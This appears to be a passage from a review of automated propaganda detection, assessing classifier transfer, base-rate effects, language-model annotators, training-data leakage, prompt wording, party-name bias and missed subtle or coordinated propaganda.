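### Other conflicts and other kinds of text

HQP+ adds 1,000 tweets about Muslims in India and 1,000 about the Uyghurs in China. Maarouf and colleagues trained BERTweet on both sets together with the data on Russian propaganda. Its AUC was 92% for Russian propaganda, 82% for the tweets about the Uyghurs and 78% for those about Muslims in India.

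The Indian result is weak, although they call this performance "largely robust". A third of those tweets are propaganda, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of 50%, and BERTweet reached 54%. The training data also included tweets on each subject, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detector would work on a conflict absent from that data.

The tone of propaganda also differs between the subjects. The Indian propaganda tweets used fewer angry words than the other tweets, and the Uyghur ones used more. But a detector that relied on angry language would misclassify both a Uyghur tweet labelled as propaganda that describes the people of Xinjiang smiling brightly and enjoying life's pleasures, and one labelled as not propaganda that calls the Chinese government fascist.

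Wang and colleagues also tested how well classifiers transfer between less similar kinds of text, namely news, speeches and the tweets in TWE. For speeches, they assumed that Goebbels was more propagandistic than Churchill, and Trump more than Obama, and labelled all the text by speaker. Half of each collection is propaganda, so flagging everything as propaganda gives an F1 of 66.7%. The table shows the best F1 for each pairing, in percent. The false positive rates are calculated from precision and recall.

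| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Tweets | 53.2 | 83.1 | 64.9 | 73 |
| News sentences | Tweets | 57.0 | 72.3 | 63.7 | 55 |
| Speech sentences | Tweets | 48.4 | 88.9 | 62.7 | 95 |
| Tweets | News articles | 64.6 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 37 |
| Tweets | News sentences | 53.4 | 85.5 | 65.7 | 75 |
| Tweets | Speech sentences | 51.7 | 98.1 | 67.7 | 92 |

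No detector trained on news or speeches beat the 66.7% F1 score that comes from flagging every tweet. The one trained on news articles flagged 83% of the troll tweets but also 73% of the ordinary ones. However, F1 is a harsh measure here, because the detector trained on tweets and tested on news articles also scored below 66.7%, even though it flagged 67% of the propaganda and only 37% of the rest. Something it learned from tweets therefore applied to news.

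Short texts are only one possible reason for these failures. The labels came from outlets, annotators, speakers and troll accounts, so "propaganda" meant something different in each collection. Wang and colleagues also scored tweets one at a time, but a news detector might do better on groups of tweets.

Transfer worked better when the labels had the same meaning. Vijayaraghavan and Vosoughi trained their model on TWEETSPIN and tested it on sentences from the news corpus, which is labeled with the same 18 techniques. Without any training on news, the model reached an F1 of 58.1%, compared with 46.8% for flagging every sentence and 57.7% for a BERT model trained on the news corpus.

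### When propaganda is rare

If only 0.1% of posts are propaganda, most of the posts that HQP's best model flags will be false alarms, and the same is true of a better detector. Take one with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Among 100,000 posts, it finds 90 of the 100 that are propaganda and wrongly flags 4,995 others. Its precision is

90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

so more than 98 of every 100 flagged posts are not propaganda. For half of the flags to be right at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

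TWEETSPIN's workers took about 30 seconds per tweet. At that speed, one person could check the 5,085 flagged posts in about 42 hours. This may be worthwhile for a team investigating a particular campaign, since reading all 100,000 posts would take more than 800 hours.

Researchers who measure propaganda by the share of flagged posts usually skip this check. In the example, the detector flags 5.09% of posts when 0.1% are propaganda. If the amount of propaganda doubled, the detector would flag 5.17%. A rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 5.09% would have the same effect with no increase in propaganda.

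## Do large language models judge propaganda better?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can label a text as propaganda without training on labeled propaganda. In zero-shot prompting, a researcher gives the model the text and instructions, usually with definitions of propaganda techniques. Few-shot prompting adds a few labeled examples. Researchers can also fine-tune the model, or have several models label the same text and then resolve differences between the labels.

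A model that works from definitions can't learn the house styles of ten websites from outlet labels, so it should handle unfamiliar material better. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) cites research in which prompted language models still worked on new kinds of text, while a BERT model fine-tuned on several datasets did not.

Most prompts ask for a yes or no, or for a list of techniques, so researchers who want a score have to build one. They can take the share of sentences that the model flags, or run the same prompt ten times and take the share of yes answers. But the second number only measures how consistent the model is, so a text that the model wrongly labels propaganda all ten times scores 1.0.

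Kimmeth and colleagues avoid this problem by using a fine-tuned transformer to set the score. The transformer's probability determines the colour of each highlighted sentence, and the language model can't change it. A flagged sentence stays highlighted even if the language model finds no technique in it. This makes the scores easier to reproduce, but it ignores a possibly useful second check.

### Six models on 400 short texts

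In *Council of LLMs*, Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 on 200 sentences from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus and 200 posts on X from journalists at politically biased outlets. Half of each set was propaganda. The prompt told the model to act as an annotator for "a neutral corporation" and defined 17 propaganda techniques. If the model named any of them, the researchers recorded its judgment as "propaganda".

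The table gives averages over three runs, in percent. F1 here is the average of the F1 for propaganda and the F1 for everything else, so a classifier that flagged every text would score 33. The false positive rates come from the class-by-class results in the paper's appendix.

| Model | News: recall | News: false positive rate | News: F1 | X: recall | X: false positive rate | X: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
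| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 42 | 74 | 79 | 26 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 45 | 73 | 73 | 20 | 76 |
| o3 | 96 | 55 | 68 | 86 | 44 | 70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90 | 39 | 75 | 67 | 27 | 70 |
| QwQ-32B | 97 | 56 | 68 | 90 | 60 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 95 | 44 | 75 | 81 | 44 | 68 |

In news articles, all six models found at least 90% of the propaganda but also flagged 39% to 56% of the other sentences. On X, however, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B flagged slightly fewer posts than people did.

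The council in the paper's title did not help much. Each model read the anonymous labels and reasons of all three models in its group (the GPT models or the open ones), including its own, and then gave a final answer. This lowered F1 by one to five points for four of the models and raised it by one to four points for o3 and QwQ-32B, which had done worst on news alone.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the quality of a council's members limits how well it performs. It also matters whether the members make different mistakes, because a vote can't correct an error that most of them share. On news, all the models erred in the same direction. After reading the other models' reasons, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 57% of the non-propaganda sentences, up from 45%.

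### Why a balanced sample flatters precision

GPT-4o's precision was 68% on the news sentences, half of which were propaganda. In the 2019 test set from the same corpus, only 24% of sentences contained a propaganda technique. At the same error rates, GPT-4o would correctly flag about 23 of the 24 propaganda sentences in every 100 and wrongly flag about 34 of the other 76, so its precision would be about 40%.

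At that base rate, GPT-4o's F1 for propaganda alone would be 56%, and the best of the six models, Qwen3-32B, would reach 57%. The sentence detector that Da San Martino and colleagues trained in 2019 reached 61%. These figures are too close to rank the detectors, because with only 100 non-propaganda sentences in the sample, a measured false positive rate of 45% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 55%. But the language models clearly weren't far ahead of a much smaller model trained on the corpus.

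### What the models wrongly flagged

Loaded language was the technique the models flagged most often in their false positives. The GPT models also often flagged name calling and doubt. On X they flagged slogans as well, perhaps because of capital letters and punchy phrasing. The open models often flagged causal oversimplification or exaggeration.

Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are especially sensitive to certain techniques. That may be true, but loaded language and name calling also make up half of the human labels in the news corpus, so a model that over-flagged every technique to the same degree would probably still flag these two most often. Comparing the false flags for each technique with the correct ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

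The researchers also sorted the false positives by the quality of the model's explanation.

- In a defensible disagreement, the model's reading is a reasonable alternative to the human one. One model saw doubt in the question "What could possibly go wrong at Norwich?"
- An overreaching explanation fits the wording of a definition but not the context. One sentence reported that a firearms expert had questioned the lack of flashes from a gunman's hotel windows. The model labeled it as appeal to authority and doubt.
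- An unsupported explanation has no good basis in the text. A model found loaded language in a notice offering free updates from the website Freedom Outpost, because "freedom" has positive connotations.

Some apparent errors are therefore debatable, which fits the evidence that human annotators miss many techniques. But Sharma and colleagues don't say how many disagreements belong in each group, and the sorting is a matter of judgment. For example, they consider the name calling label defensible for "The unfortunate Dowden suffers from memory loss", although the sentence could just as well express sympathy.

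### People and models labeling together

The best result in *Council of LLMs* came from combining human and machine labels. Two people labeled each post on X, and a third decided the final label. When GPT-4o replaced the third person, its F1 against the final human labels was 84%, compared with 76% when it worked alone. The other five models scored 66% to 78% in the same role.

GPT-4o was given two of the human opinions behind the gold labels, so this result doesn't show that it judged the posts better. Suppose the two annotators agreed on 70% of the posts and the third person always accepted a label they agreed on. Copying their shared labels and tossing a coin for the rest would then match the gold labels 85% of the time. Sharma and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed, so it isn't clear what GPT-4o added.

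In a follow-up test, GPT-4o chose between the labels of one human annotator and GPT-4.1, with a reported F1 of 79%. This is a gain of about five correctly labelled posts out of 200 over GPT-4o alone. The class-by-class figures for this test are probably a copying error. Recall is 0.90 for propaganda and 0.61 for the rest, which average 0.755, but the reported overall recall is 0.79. The same four figures also appear for Qwen3-32B on news and for o3 in the first hybrid test, where they match the overall results.

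*Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* had the model annotate first. Llama 3.3 70B marked suspicious spans in HQP's propaganda tweets and named a technique for each. Three people then saw these suggestions and chose each tweet's main technique. All three agreed on 48% of tweets, up from 8% when another group had worked without suggestions. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.12 to 0.59, and the average time per tweet fell from 152 seconds to 41.

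The saving in time is useful, though two of the three annotators had taken part in the earlier round and may have become faster with practice. The rise in agreement is harder to interpret, because three people who see the same suggestion will agree more often even if it is wrong. The annotators did not see which main technique the model chose, but they could often have guessed it, because in 77% of tweets with at least three spans the model's choice matched the label of the first span. Their majority choice agreed closely with the model's (kappa 0.84). Without an independent set of labels, nobody can tell whether the suggestions made the annotators more accurate or only made them agree more.

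Stähelin and colleagues contrast the same figure, 0.59, with the 0.31 for labels of a tweet's aim. If their 0.59 comes from this experiment, the model's suggestions account for part of the apparent advantage of technique labels over aim labels.

A fairer way to compare people and models is to have someone grade both. Sabol and Horák (2025), in *Fine-grained and Dense Annotation of Czech Propaganda Using Large Language Models*, had two language models mark manipulative passages in Czech news paragraphs. Two annotators then judged these passages and others that people had marked earlier. Across all techniques combined, they accepted 86% of the passages marked by people, 83% of those from GPT-OSS 120B and 65% of those from DeepSeek R1. Some of DeepSeek's failures were formatting errors, such as unwanted explanations.

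GPT-OSS therefore came close to the human standard on this test, and it also marked passages that the original annotators had skipped. However, the test was easier than ordinary scoring because each prompt covered only one technique, and two-thirds of the paragraphs were known to contain it. Colours also showed the judges which passages came from a person and which from a model, and the judges agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.38 for GPT-OSS and 0.43 for DeepSeek.

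### Newer models and different questions

Older scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. *Unmasking Propaganda* gave language models from 2023 to 2025 whole articles from the SemEval-2020 corpus and asked which of 14 techniques each article contained. F1 was 43% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 59% for GPT-4o and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Competitors in SemEval-2020 had a different task, naming the technique in a given span, so the 64% is not directly comparable with the competition's 62%, though the paper presents it as a new record.

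The reported recalls imply that the test articles have about 358 correct labels in total, or four to five per article. A program that listed all 14 techniques for every article would have an F1 of roughly 51% if the test used the corpus's 75 development articles, or 44% if it used the 90 test articles. Gemini's F1 of 64% is a modest improvement on that. Its F1 was 94% for loaded language, which nearly every article contains, and 18% for bandwagon.

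Two studies include models released in 2026, and their results differ. Tonneau and colleagues had models judge whether a search result supported a particular Russian narrative, such as the claim that sanctions mainly hurt the European Union. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 71% on English translations and 73% on the original texts. Three smaller models that the researchers trained on their own labels reached only about 50%. On the translations, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 73% and a recall of 69%, which works out to a false positive rate of about 5.5%, far lower than any in *Council of LLMs*.

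*ProBel* tested whether a short text, usually a single sentence of news, contains any of 23 propaganda techniques. 28% of the English texts do. The table gives the average F1 of the two classes, in percent.

| System | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 47.0 | 49.9 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 65.7 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 67.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 68.3 | 43.9 |
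| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 73.5 | 76.3 |

In this comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, did no better on English than a small 2024 model, and a fine-tuned version of the small model beat both.

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions asked. Judging whether an article supports the claim that sanctions mainly hurt Europe takes reading comprehension, which strong language models are good at. Many of the search results were also neutral or off the subject, which makes false positives easier to avoid. Whether "shameful" is loaded enough to count depends on where a particular group of annotators drew the line, which a model can't infer from a short definition.

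The amount of training data also differed. Tonneau and colleagues had only 388 positive examples, while *ProBel* has tens of thousands of labeled texts. Some of what a model learns from such data seems to be specific to one collection. Training a model on *ProBel*'s enlarged English data for the yes-or-no task alone raised F1 from 58% to 71% on the new test set but lowered it from 64% to 59% on the original one.

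Neither study tested the strongest models available in late 2026. A better model could reduce overflagging, especially if the prompt explained what the annotators counted as propaganda. But a higher score would be hard to interpret on tests where trained people disagree so much. Tonneau and colleagues' coders agreed only moderately even on the question about narratives (alpha = 0.54).

### When the answers may be in the training data

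Language models learn from web text, which may include published test data. If the training text contains a test article together with its labels, the model may reproduce the memorized labels. This is called leakage, and it makes a model score higher on the test than it would on new articles.

The Propaganda Techniques Corpus has been public since 2019, so the models in *Council of LLMs* and *Unmasking Propaganda* could have been trained on at least some of it. Neither paper tests for this. The high false positive rates show that the models hadn't memorized all the labels, but having some of them in the training data could still have raised the scores.

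Newly labeled texts are a better test. Tonneau and colleagues' labels date from 2026, and researchers must request access to them, so GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have learned them. The web pages date from January 2024 or earlier and may well have been in its training data, but training on a page helps much less than training on its label. *ProBel*'s English data includes 97 newly added articles as well as reused older ones. A study could report scores for old and new articles separately, since a large drop on the new ones would suggest leakage.

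Leakage can also occur more subtly, through an outlet's reputation. If a model's training data included Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, the model might judge an article by its outlet's name, even if the training data contained no propaganda dataset.

### How much the wording of the prompt matters

In *Unmasking Propaganda*, asking GPT-4.1 to explain each technique it named raised recall from 71% to 95% but cut precision from 54% to 37%. Its F1 fell from 61% to 53%, barely above the score for listing every technique. A model that has to explain its answers can apparently justify almost any label, as happened with Freedom Outpost. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed much less, losing only two points of F1.

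Stähelin and colleagues compared asking a model directly for a tweet's broad aim with asking it to name a specific technique first. With their own list of labels, naming the technique first lowered Qwen3-14B's weighted F1 from 48% to 33% before fine-tuning and from 69% to 61% after it.

A very poor result can also come from a bad prompt. Afroz, Vardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles*, asked GPT-4o-mini whether Indian news articles favoured the government, favoured the opposition or were neutral. With a plain prompt, the model scored 47% on articles about a citizenship law, well below the roughly 70% of fine-tuned models. Its average recall over the three classes was exactly one-third, and its other scores also match those of a program that calls every article neutral. The model reached 74% with a longer procedure, in which it first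 extracted the people and institutions and described how the article portrays them, so the 47% is a poor measure of its ability.

Smaller changes to the prompt often affect the results less. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* shuffled the order of the examples and definitions five times, and the model chose the same main technique every time for 94% of tweets. When Tonneau and colleagues removed one instruction from their prompt, F1 changed by less than one point.

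Sometimes a high false positive rate is intentional. The filter in *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (2026) lets doubtful posts through so that later steps can examine them. This suits a search tool, but averaging its flags would overstate how much manipulation there is.

### Do party and source names change the label?

A language model may judge the same words differently depending on who seems to have said them. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, tested this with 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They showed four models each statement, first without a party name and then with each of four party names, as in "We [Greens] stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". The models had to classify each statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

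Adding the Greens' name made a positive label 14 percentage points more likely on average, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made a negative label 17 points more likely. The names of the centre-left and centre-right parties also shifted the models' labels, whereas in the original experiment with ten human coders, only the Greens and the Freedom Party had an effect. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the bias.

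Using the party's name to judge a statement is sometimes reasonable, since a "modern and objective" immigration policy may well mean something different coming from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. But the models relied on the name more rigidly than people did. When a statement that already seemed negative without a name carried the Freedom Party's name, all the models labeled it negative nearly 100% of the time, compared with 80% for people.

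The effect also depended on the subject. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test with 200 statements on mostly less divisive issues and found no systematic difference between parties. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

These labels record a position on immigration, and nobody seems to have published the same experiment for propaganda. Researchers could easily run it by swapping the party names in a set of posts and counting how many labels change. If party names affect propaganda labels too, equally heated messages from two forums could get different scores because they mention different parties.

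Evidence on the effect of source names is even more limited. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* removed usernames and links from HQP's propaganda tweets and found no significant change in how often the model chose each technique. This is only mildly reassuring because the test compared totals, so changes to individual tweets could have cancelled out. The test also used only tweets that people had already labeled as propaganda, so it can't show whether a well-known name leads the model to label an ordinary post as propaganda.

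## Why is partisan opinion mistaken for manipulation, and what is missed?

In their study of the 2019 British general election, Hristakieva and colleagues (2022) printed twelve tweets with the labels they had assigned using Proppy. Six came from tactical voters, who wanted supporters of other parties to unite against the Conservatives, and all six were labelled "propaganda". The other six came from a campaign for women born in the 1950s, whose state pension age had risen, and were labelled "not propaganda". The table shows three from each group, some shortened.

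| Group | Tweet | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical voters | "Boris Johnson unfit to be Prime Minister" | Propaganda |
| Tactical voters | "beyond desperate and beyond tin pot banana republic actions if true" | Propaganda |
| Tactical voters | "Here is vocal #RemainerNow and life long Tory voter @OborneTweets on #GE2019" | Propaganda |
| Pension campaigners | "I'm voting Labour for a million green jobs" | Not propaganda |
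| Pension campaigners | "WASPI Women won't be silenced" | Not propaganda |
| Pension campaigners | "Owen Jones: 'They don't want you to vote. Defy them'" | Not propaganda |

Both groups were trying to win people over. The tweet about green jobs also asks readers to share their own reasons for voting Labour. The groups differ most clearly in tone. Most of the tactical voters' tweets attack or mock someone, usually Boris Johnson, while the campaigners mostly encourage their own side. But warning voters that a candidate is unfit for office is a normal part of an election. The tweet that called Johnson unfit linked to an article by his former boss, whose opinion voters might reasonably want to know.

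The tweet about the "life long Tory voter" contains no insult and hardly any emotional language. Its label may come from the surrounding text, because Proppy scored article-length chunks of a user's tweets. Removing the tweet and scoring the chunk again would test this. If the score only falls from 0.70 to 0.69, the label has very little to do with that tweet. A furious tweet can also go unflagged because the tweets around it are calm.

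Twelve chosen examples can't give an error rate, and chunking makes it hard to say what caused any one label. Articles and single sentences give better evidence about why detectors flag ordinary opinion.

### Opinion in the training data

Opinion columns judge, generalise and urge readers to act, as propaganda does. If most of the propaganda in the training data is opinion and most of the other text is reporting, a detector can do well just by recognising opinion. Satire is also at risk of being mistaken for propaganda, because a satirist may exaggerate or imitate propaganda to ridicule it.

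Most articles in one widely used corpus appear to be opinion pieces. *SemEval-2023 Task 3* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) reports on news articles that annotators labelled as opinion, reporting or satire and also marked for 23 persuasion techniques. The English training and development sets have 536 articles, exactly as many as the corpus for the 2020 competition on propaganda techniques, so these are probably the same articles with revised labels. Of the 516 articles included in the genre counts, 402 (78%) are opinion.

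Jose and colleagues took most of their propaganda examples from an earlier version of this corpus and nearly all their non-propaganda examples from QProp. If the QProp articles contain more straight reporting, which seems likely, their detector could have learned to treat opinion as a sign of propaganda.

Developers of genre classifiers can make the reverse mistake. To get more training data for the 2023 competition, *Hitachi at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023) took examples of "reporting" from outlets such as the BBC and *The Economist*, and examples of "opinion" from InfoWars, True Pundit and similar sites. A classifier trained on these examples could learn to associate opinion with the style of sites like InfoWars, and it would see few opinion columns from respected newspapers.

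Counts of the techniques annotators find in a typical opinion piece and a typical report would be useful, but Piskorski and colleagues report counts by language instead of by genre. Their three English sets do, however, contain very different mixtures of genres. The last column is calculated from their totals.

| English set | Opinion | Reporting | Satire | Techniques per article | Techniques per 1,000 characters |
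|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 382 | 41 | 10 | 16.1 | 3.0 |
| Development | 20 | 54 | 9 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Test | 32 | 17 | 5 | 32.9 | 7.8 |

The training set has the fewest techniques even though 88% of it is opinion, which suggests that genre isn't the main influence. This doesn't show that reports contain more rhetoric than columns, since the sets also differ in other ways. For example, the test articles are new, while the annotators mostly kept the older labels for the others. Annotators' agreement was low before they settled the final labels (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34), so a stricter or more lenient team could easily change the counts. Comparing genres within a single set and language, ideally among articles that the same people annotated, could settle the question.

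### Words without their context

Jose and colleagues also trained a detector that looks for six techniques in single sentences. To limit false positives, they had it flag a sentence only if it estimated at least a 90% probability that the sentence used one of them. It still made mistakes that show how an innocent sentence can look like propaganda.

Some subjects call for emotive words. The detector flagged a statement that raw sugar prices were "languishing at multi-year lows" as loaded language, though this is a standard way to describe a weak market. It also tended to mislabel factual reporting as appeals to fear, as in a sentence about people in Alaska wondering when a major earthquake would strike the west coast. Accurate reports on earthquakes, wars and epidemics often contain frightening words, so a news site that covers many disasters may get a high score without trying to frighten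 anyone.

The detector treated phrases such as "our state" and "our community" as flag-waving, even in a message from someone who was "praying for our state" after an earthquake. It flagged as exaggeration a statement that Pennsylvania's electoral map is considered one of the most gerrymandered, meaning drawn to favour one party, though this may be true. Checking the claim would require comparing the map with those of other states, which a program can't do from the sentence alone. The detector identified doubt mostly by looking for questions, and it agreed so poorly with human annotators on this technique that the researchers left it out of their later analysis.

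Quotation causes a different kind of mistake. In one example, a reporter noted that fans had called a goalkeeper "useless", and the detector flagged name calling even though the reporter was only repeating the fans' insult. This problem probably affects good journalism more than propaganda, since the French press quoted people far more often than the pro-Russian campaign that Icard and colleagues studied.

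Criticism of propaganda combines both problems. Take an invented sentence from a fact-checking site: "The broadcaster's claim that refugees are 'vermin' is a disgusting lie." It repeats the slur and adds strong language. If the broadcaster made the same point more quietly, by saying that refugees "bring disease", it might get a lower score than the fact-checker. Historians of propaganda and people who report hate speech also risk high scores.

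Slogans and capital letters are common in both propaganda and public information. An election office might post "VOTE TODAY! Polls close at 10 pm" or use the hashtag #RegisterToVote, which appeared in one of the flagged British tweets. A detector that has learned to associate short, emphatic messages with propaganda may not distinguish an appeal to vote from an appeal to vote for a particular candidate.

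A politician's name can also raise an article's score, even if the article is an obituary. This effect depends on where and when the training articles were published. The ten propaganda outlets in Proppy's training data mostly cover American politics, so it probably learned more from Nancy Pelosi's name than from Jeremy Corbyn's, and names may have less effect on its scores for British tweets.

### Do more techniques lead to more false flags?

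Jose and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to write articles that were not propaganda, but their article-level detector flagged 80 of the 553 (14.4%) as propaganda. The flagged articles contained an average of 2.6 propaganda techniques, compared with 2.2 in the others. The researchers suggest that even a small increase in rhetoric can push a borderline article over the threshold.

The detector flagged 49 of 200 articles by a second model, Mistral Small 3. The difference in techniques was slightly larger, 2.6 against 2.09, but not statistically significant. Because there were fewer articles, the lack of significance is only weak evidence against the explanation. GPT-4o's articles contained only 1.2 techniques on average and the detector flagged none of them, which also fits the explanation.

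Techniques are unlikely to be the whole reason, though. When Llama wrote propaganda on request, its articles averaged 24.1 techniques, so an article with 2.6 is still far from typical propaganda if the researchers counted the same way both times. The articles' subjects may also have contributed. The number 553 matches the number of thesis statements the researchers had taken from articles classed as propaganda, so Llama was probably writing neutral articles about subjects that propaganda outlets like.

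The technique counts also came from a detector trained on the same corpus as the article-level detector, so both may have responded to the same innocent phrases. If "our state" raises both the technique count and the article's score, the two will rise together even when the article contains no flag-waving. Counts by human annotators would avoid this problem.

Some of the 80 flags may have been correct. Jose and colleagues labeled an article non-propaganda if they had asked Llama for non-propaganda, but Llama may not always have complied. Human readers mostly agreed with the detector about Llama's articles, so they might have judged some of the 80 to be propaganda too.

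### Is the error larger on one political side?

The 14.4% is a false positive rate for machine-written articles. Neither Jose and colleagues nor Hristakieva and colleagues report a rate for human-written opinion pieces, or separate rates for left-wing and right-wing texts. The size and direction of any partisan skew in their detectors are therefore unknown.

None of the ten propaganda outlets in Proppy's training data is left-wing, so Proppy might be expected to wrongly flag right-wing opinion more often than left-wing opinion. Yet the flagged British tweets mostly attack a Conservative prime minister. Perhaps hostility raises Proppy's scores more than political vocabulary does, or perhaps American political vocabulary is rare in British tweets. The side flagged more often could also differ between countries, so a test on American columns wouldn't show which side Proppy favors in British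 ones.

Measuring a skew takes a fairly large sample. If a detector wrongly flags 20% of left-wing columns and 30% of right-wing ones, a study would need about 290 columns from each side to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 from each side, the margin of error on the ten-point difference would be about 12 points.

A difference in average scores between right-wing and left-wing columns could also come from their subjects, for example if the right-wing columns in the sample were mostly about crime and the left-wing ones mostly about libraries. Researchers would have to match the columns by subject before concluding that the detector treats the two sides differently.

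### When a false flag is a dispute about the word

A defender of the detector could argue that partisan opinion pieces often are propaganda. A tweet that calls Johnson unfit for office during an election campaign counts as propaganda under the Institute for Propaganda Analysis' broad 1938 definition.

This is a good defense of the six flags, but it means Proppy missed the other six tweets. The tweet about voting Labour for green jobs also tries to influence an election, and the pension campaigners have an equally clear aim. If all twelve tweets are propaganda, Proppy's labels have 100% precision but only 50% recall. Under a narrower definition that requires manipulation or control of information, probably none of the twelve is propaganda, in which case all six flags are wrong.

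Neither definition separates the tactical voters from the pension campaigners. A measure of hostility towards opponents would come closer to separating them. Hostility may be worth measuring, but a researcher who calls it propaganda will make a negative campaign look more manipulative than a positive one, even though a party can mislead voters just as badly with a cheerful promise it doesn't intend to keep.

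The flagged sentences in the sugar price, goalkeeper and earthquake prayer examples aren't part of any obvious attempt to steer opinion, so the flags are mistakes under either definition. Someone who checks a detector's flags should therefore first record whether each text is meant to persuade anyone, and then whether the persuasion is manipulative. Users need to agree on what they want to measure if most of the supposed errors are open argument, but they need a better detector if most are neutral reports.

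### Propaganda that a detector doesn't notice

An article's wording doesn't show which facts it leaves out, as with the article about Senator Manchin. The 23 techniques in the 2023 competition include vagueness, oversimplification and false choices, but not the omission of an important fact. So even a perfect detector of those techniques could give a calmly written, one-sided article a score of zero.

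State media can omit important facts while writing in the style of a news agency. A hypothetical report might read: "The operation is proceeding according to plan. Residents received food and medicine on Tuesday." It contains no insults, slogans or appeals to fear, but it may leave out that the army destroyed the residents' homes on Monday. A detector trained on angry articles from American websites would be unlikely to flag it.

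The usual lists of propaganda techniques include repetition, but annotators look for it within a single article. Jose and colleagues had to leave it out because their detector processes one sentence at a time. Campaigns often repeat a message across many accounts, which even a detector that processes whole articles can't detect.

The two tweets about voting Labour are a mild example. Both follow the same pattern, with "the final say on Brexit" in one and "a million green jobs" in the other, and both link to a page called "I'm Voting Labour…". A campaign website probably supplied the wording. A party giving its supporters a message to share isn't sinister, but such planning is closer to the 1938 definition than a spontaneous insult is. Proppy couldn't detect the pattern across users because each chunk contained only one person's tweets.

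Hristakieva and colleagues also left retweets out of the scoring. The communities they studied shared about 3.9 million tweets, of which only 343,750 (8.9%) were distinct originals. Excluding retweets was sensible for describing how users write, but it means that a slogan counts once in the propaganda scores however many people retweeted it. The researchers measured coordination separately, so their study doesn't ignore repetition altogether.

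### Subtle persuasion written by AI

A propagandist can also ask a language model to remove the cues that detectors look for. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* tests this with Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 machine-written texts in six languages. For the English part, the researchers started with 1,500 persuasive passages written by people, split equally among news articles, X posts by diplomats and other officials, and arguments from a Reddit forum. Four language models then produced new versions of each passage by paraphrasing it, making its persuasion subtler or stronger, or writing a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary.

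The same four models then classified texts as persuasive or non-persuasive, with instructions but no examples. Half of the texts in each test were persuasive, so flagging every text would give an F1 of 66.7%. The table shows the results for the English news passages, in percent.

| Detector | Written by people | Subtle version | Stronger version | New text from a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 74.0 | 40.3 | 81.5 | 89.6 |
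| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.6 | 45.8 | 81.1 | 87.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.7 | 64.5 | 82.1 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.5 | 65.2 | 79.5 | 81.2 |

Paraphrasing hardly affected detection, but the subtle versions lowered F1 by an average of 20.42% relative to the human-written texts across all three English sources. The loss varied greatly between detectors. On news, F1 fell by almost half for GPT-4.1 Mini and by 14% for Gemini.

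The drop in recall is easier to interpret. When half of the texts are persuasive and f is the false positive rate,

recall = F1 × (1 + f) / (2 − F1)

For GPT-4.1 Mini, this gives 0.59 × (1 + f) for the human-written passages and 0.25 × (1 + f) for the subtle versions. If both tests used the same non-persuasive texts, f was the same in both, and the model found only about 43% as many persuasive texts after the rewriting as before, whatever its false positive rate.

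The average loss probably understates how much subtler persuasion would hurt a detector that works well to begin with. On the Reddit arguments, F1 was between 62% and 67% even for the human-written texts, so none of the four detectors clearly beat a program that flags everything. A detector that flags nearly everything loses little F1 when the persuasion becomes subtler.

The rewriting that made the texts subtler probably didn't remove the persuasion from most of them. Two trained annotators checked 400 of the English texts, and both accepted about 98% of them on the criteria concerning persuasion. But the check covered all four kinds of text together, and it didn't measure whether readers changed their minds. The subtle versions might be less effective as well as harder to detect, in which case missing them would do less harm.

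The changes in wording explain why the detectors had trouble. The subtle versions used "might" and plain statements more often, while the stronger versions used more comparatives and superlatives. A writer could replace "This shameful closure will destroy the town" with "Some residents might ask whether the closure serves the town." The second sentence still encourages opposition to the closure, but it looks more like even-handed reporting. Proppy counts both hedges and superlatives, so this rewording would also alter its features, though the experiment tested only language models.

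All four detectors date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may recognise more of the subtle texts. Tests that use obvious propaganda can't show whether they do. Jose and colleagues' detector flagged 99% of the propaganda that GPT-4o wrote for them. But they had asked GPT-4o for "propaganda-style messaging", which a campaign trying to avoid detection would not do, and the result was full of emotional language.

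### A test with matched articles

People can test how a detector treats opinion before using it. The texts they compare should differ in as few ways as possible, unlike the three Helsinki articles.

For each of several events, the user chooses a news report, a left-wing opinion piece and a right-wing one, if possible from the same newspaper. Excerpts should be about the same length, because length can affect the score. The user removes the writers' names, the newspaper's name and labels such as "Opinion", then runs the detector on all three excerpts. The scores in this table are invented.

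| Event | Report | Left-wing opinion | Right-wing opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Rail strike | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Asylum bill | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Hospital closure | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
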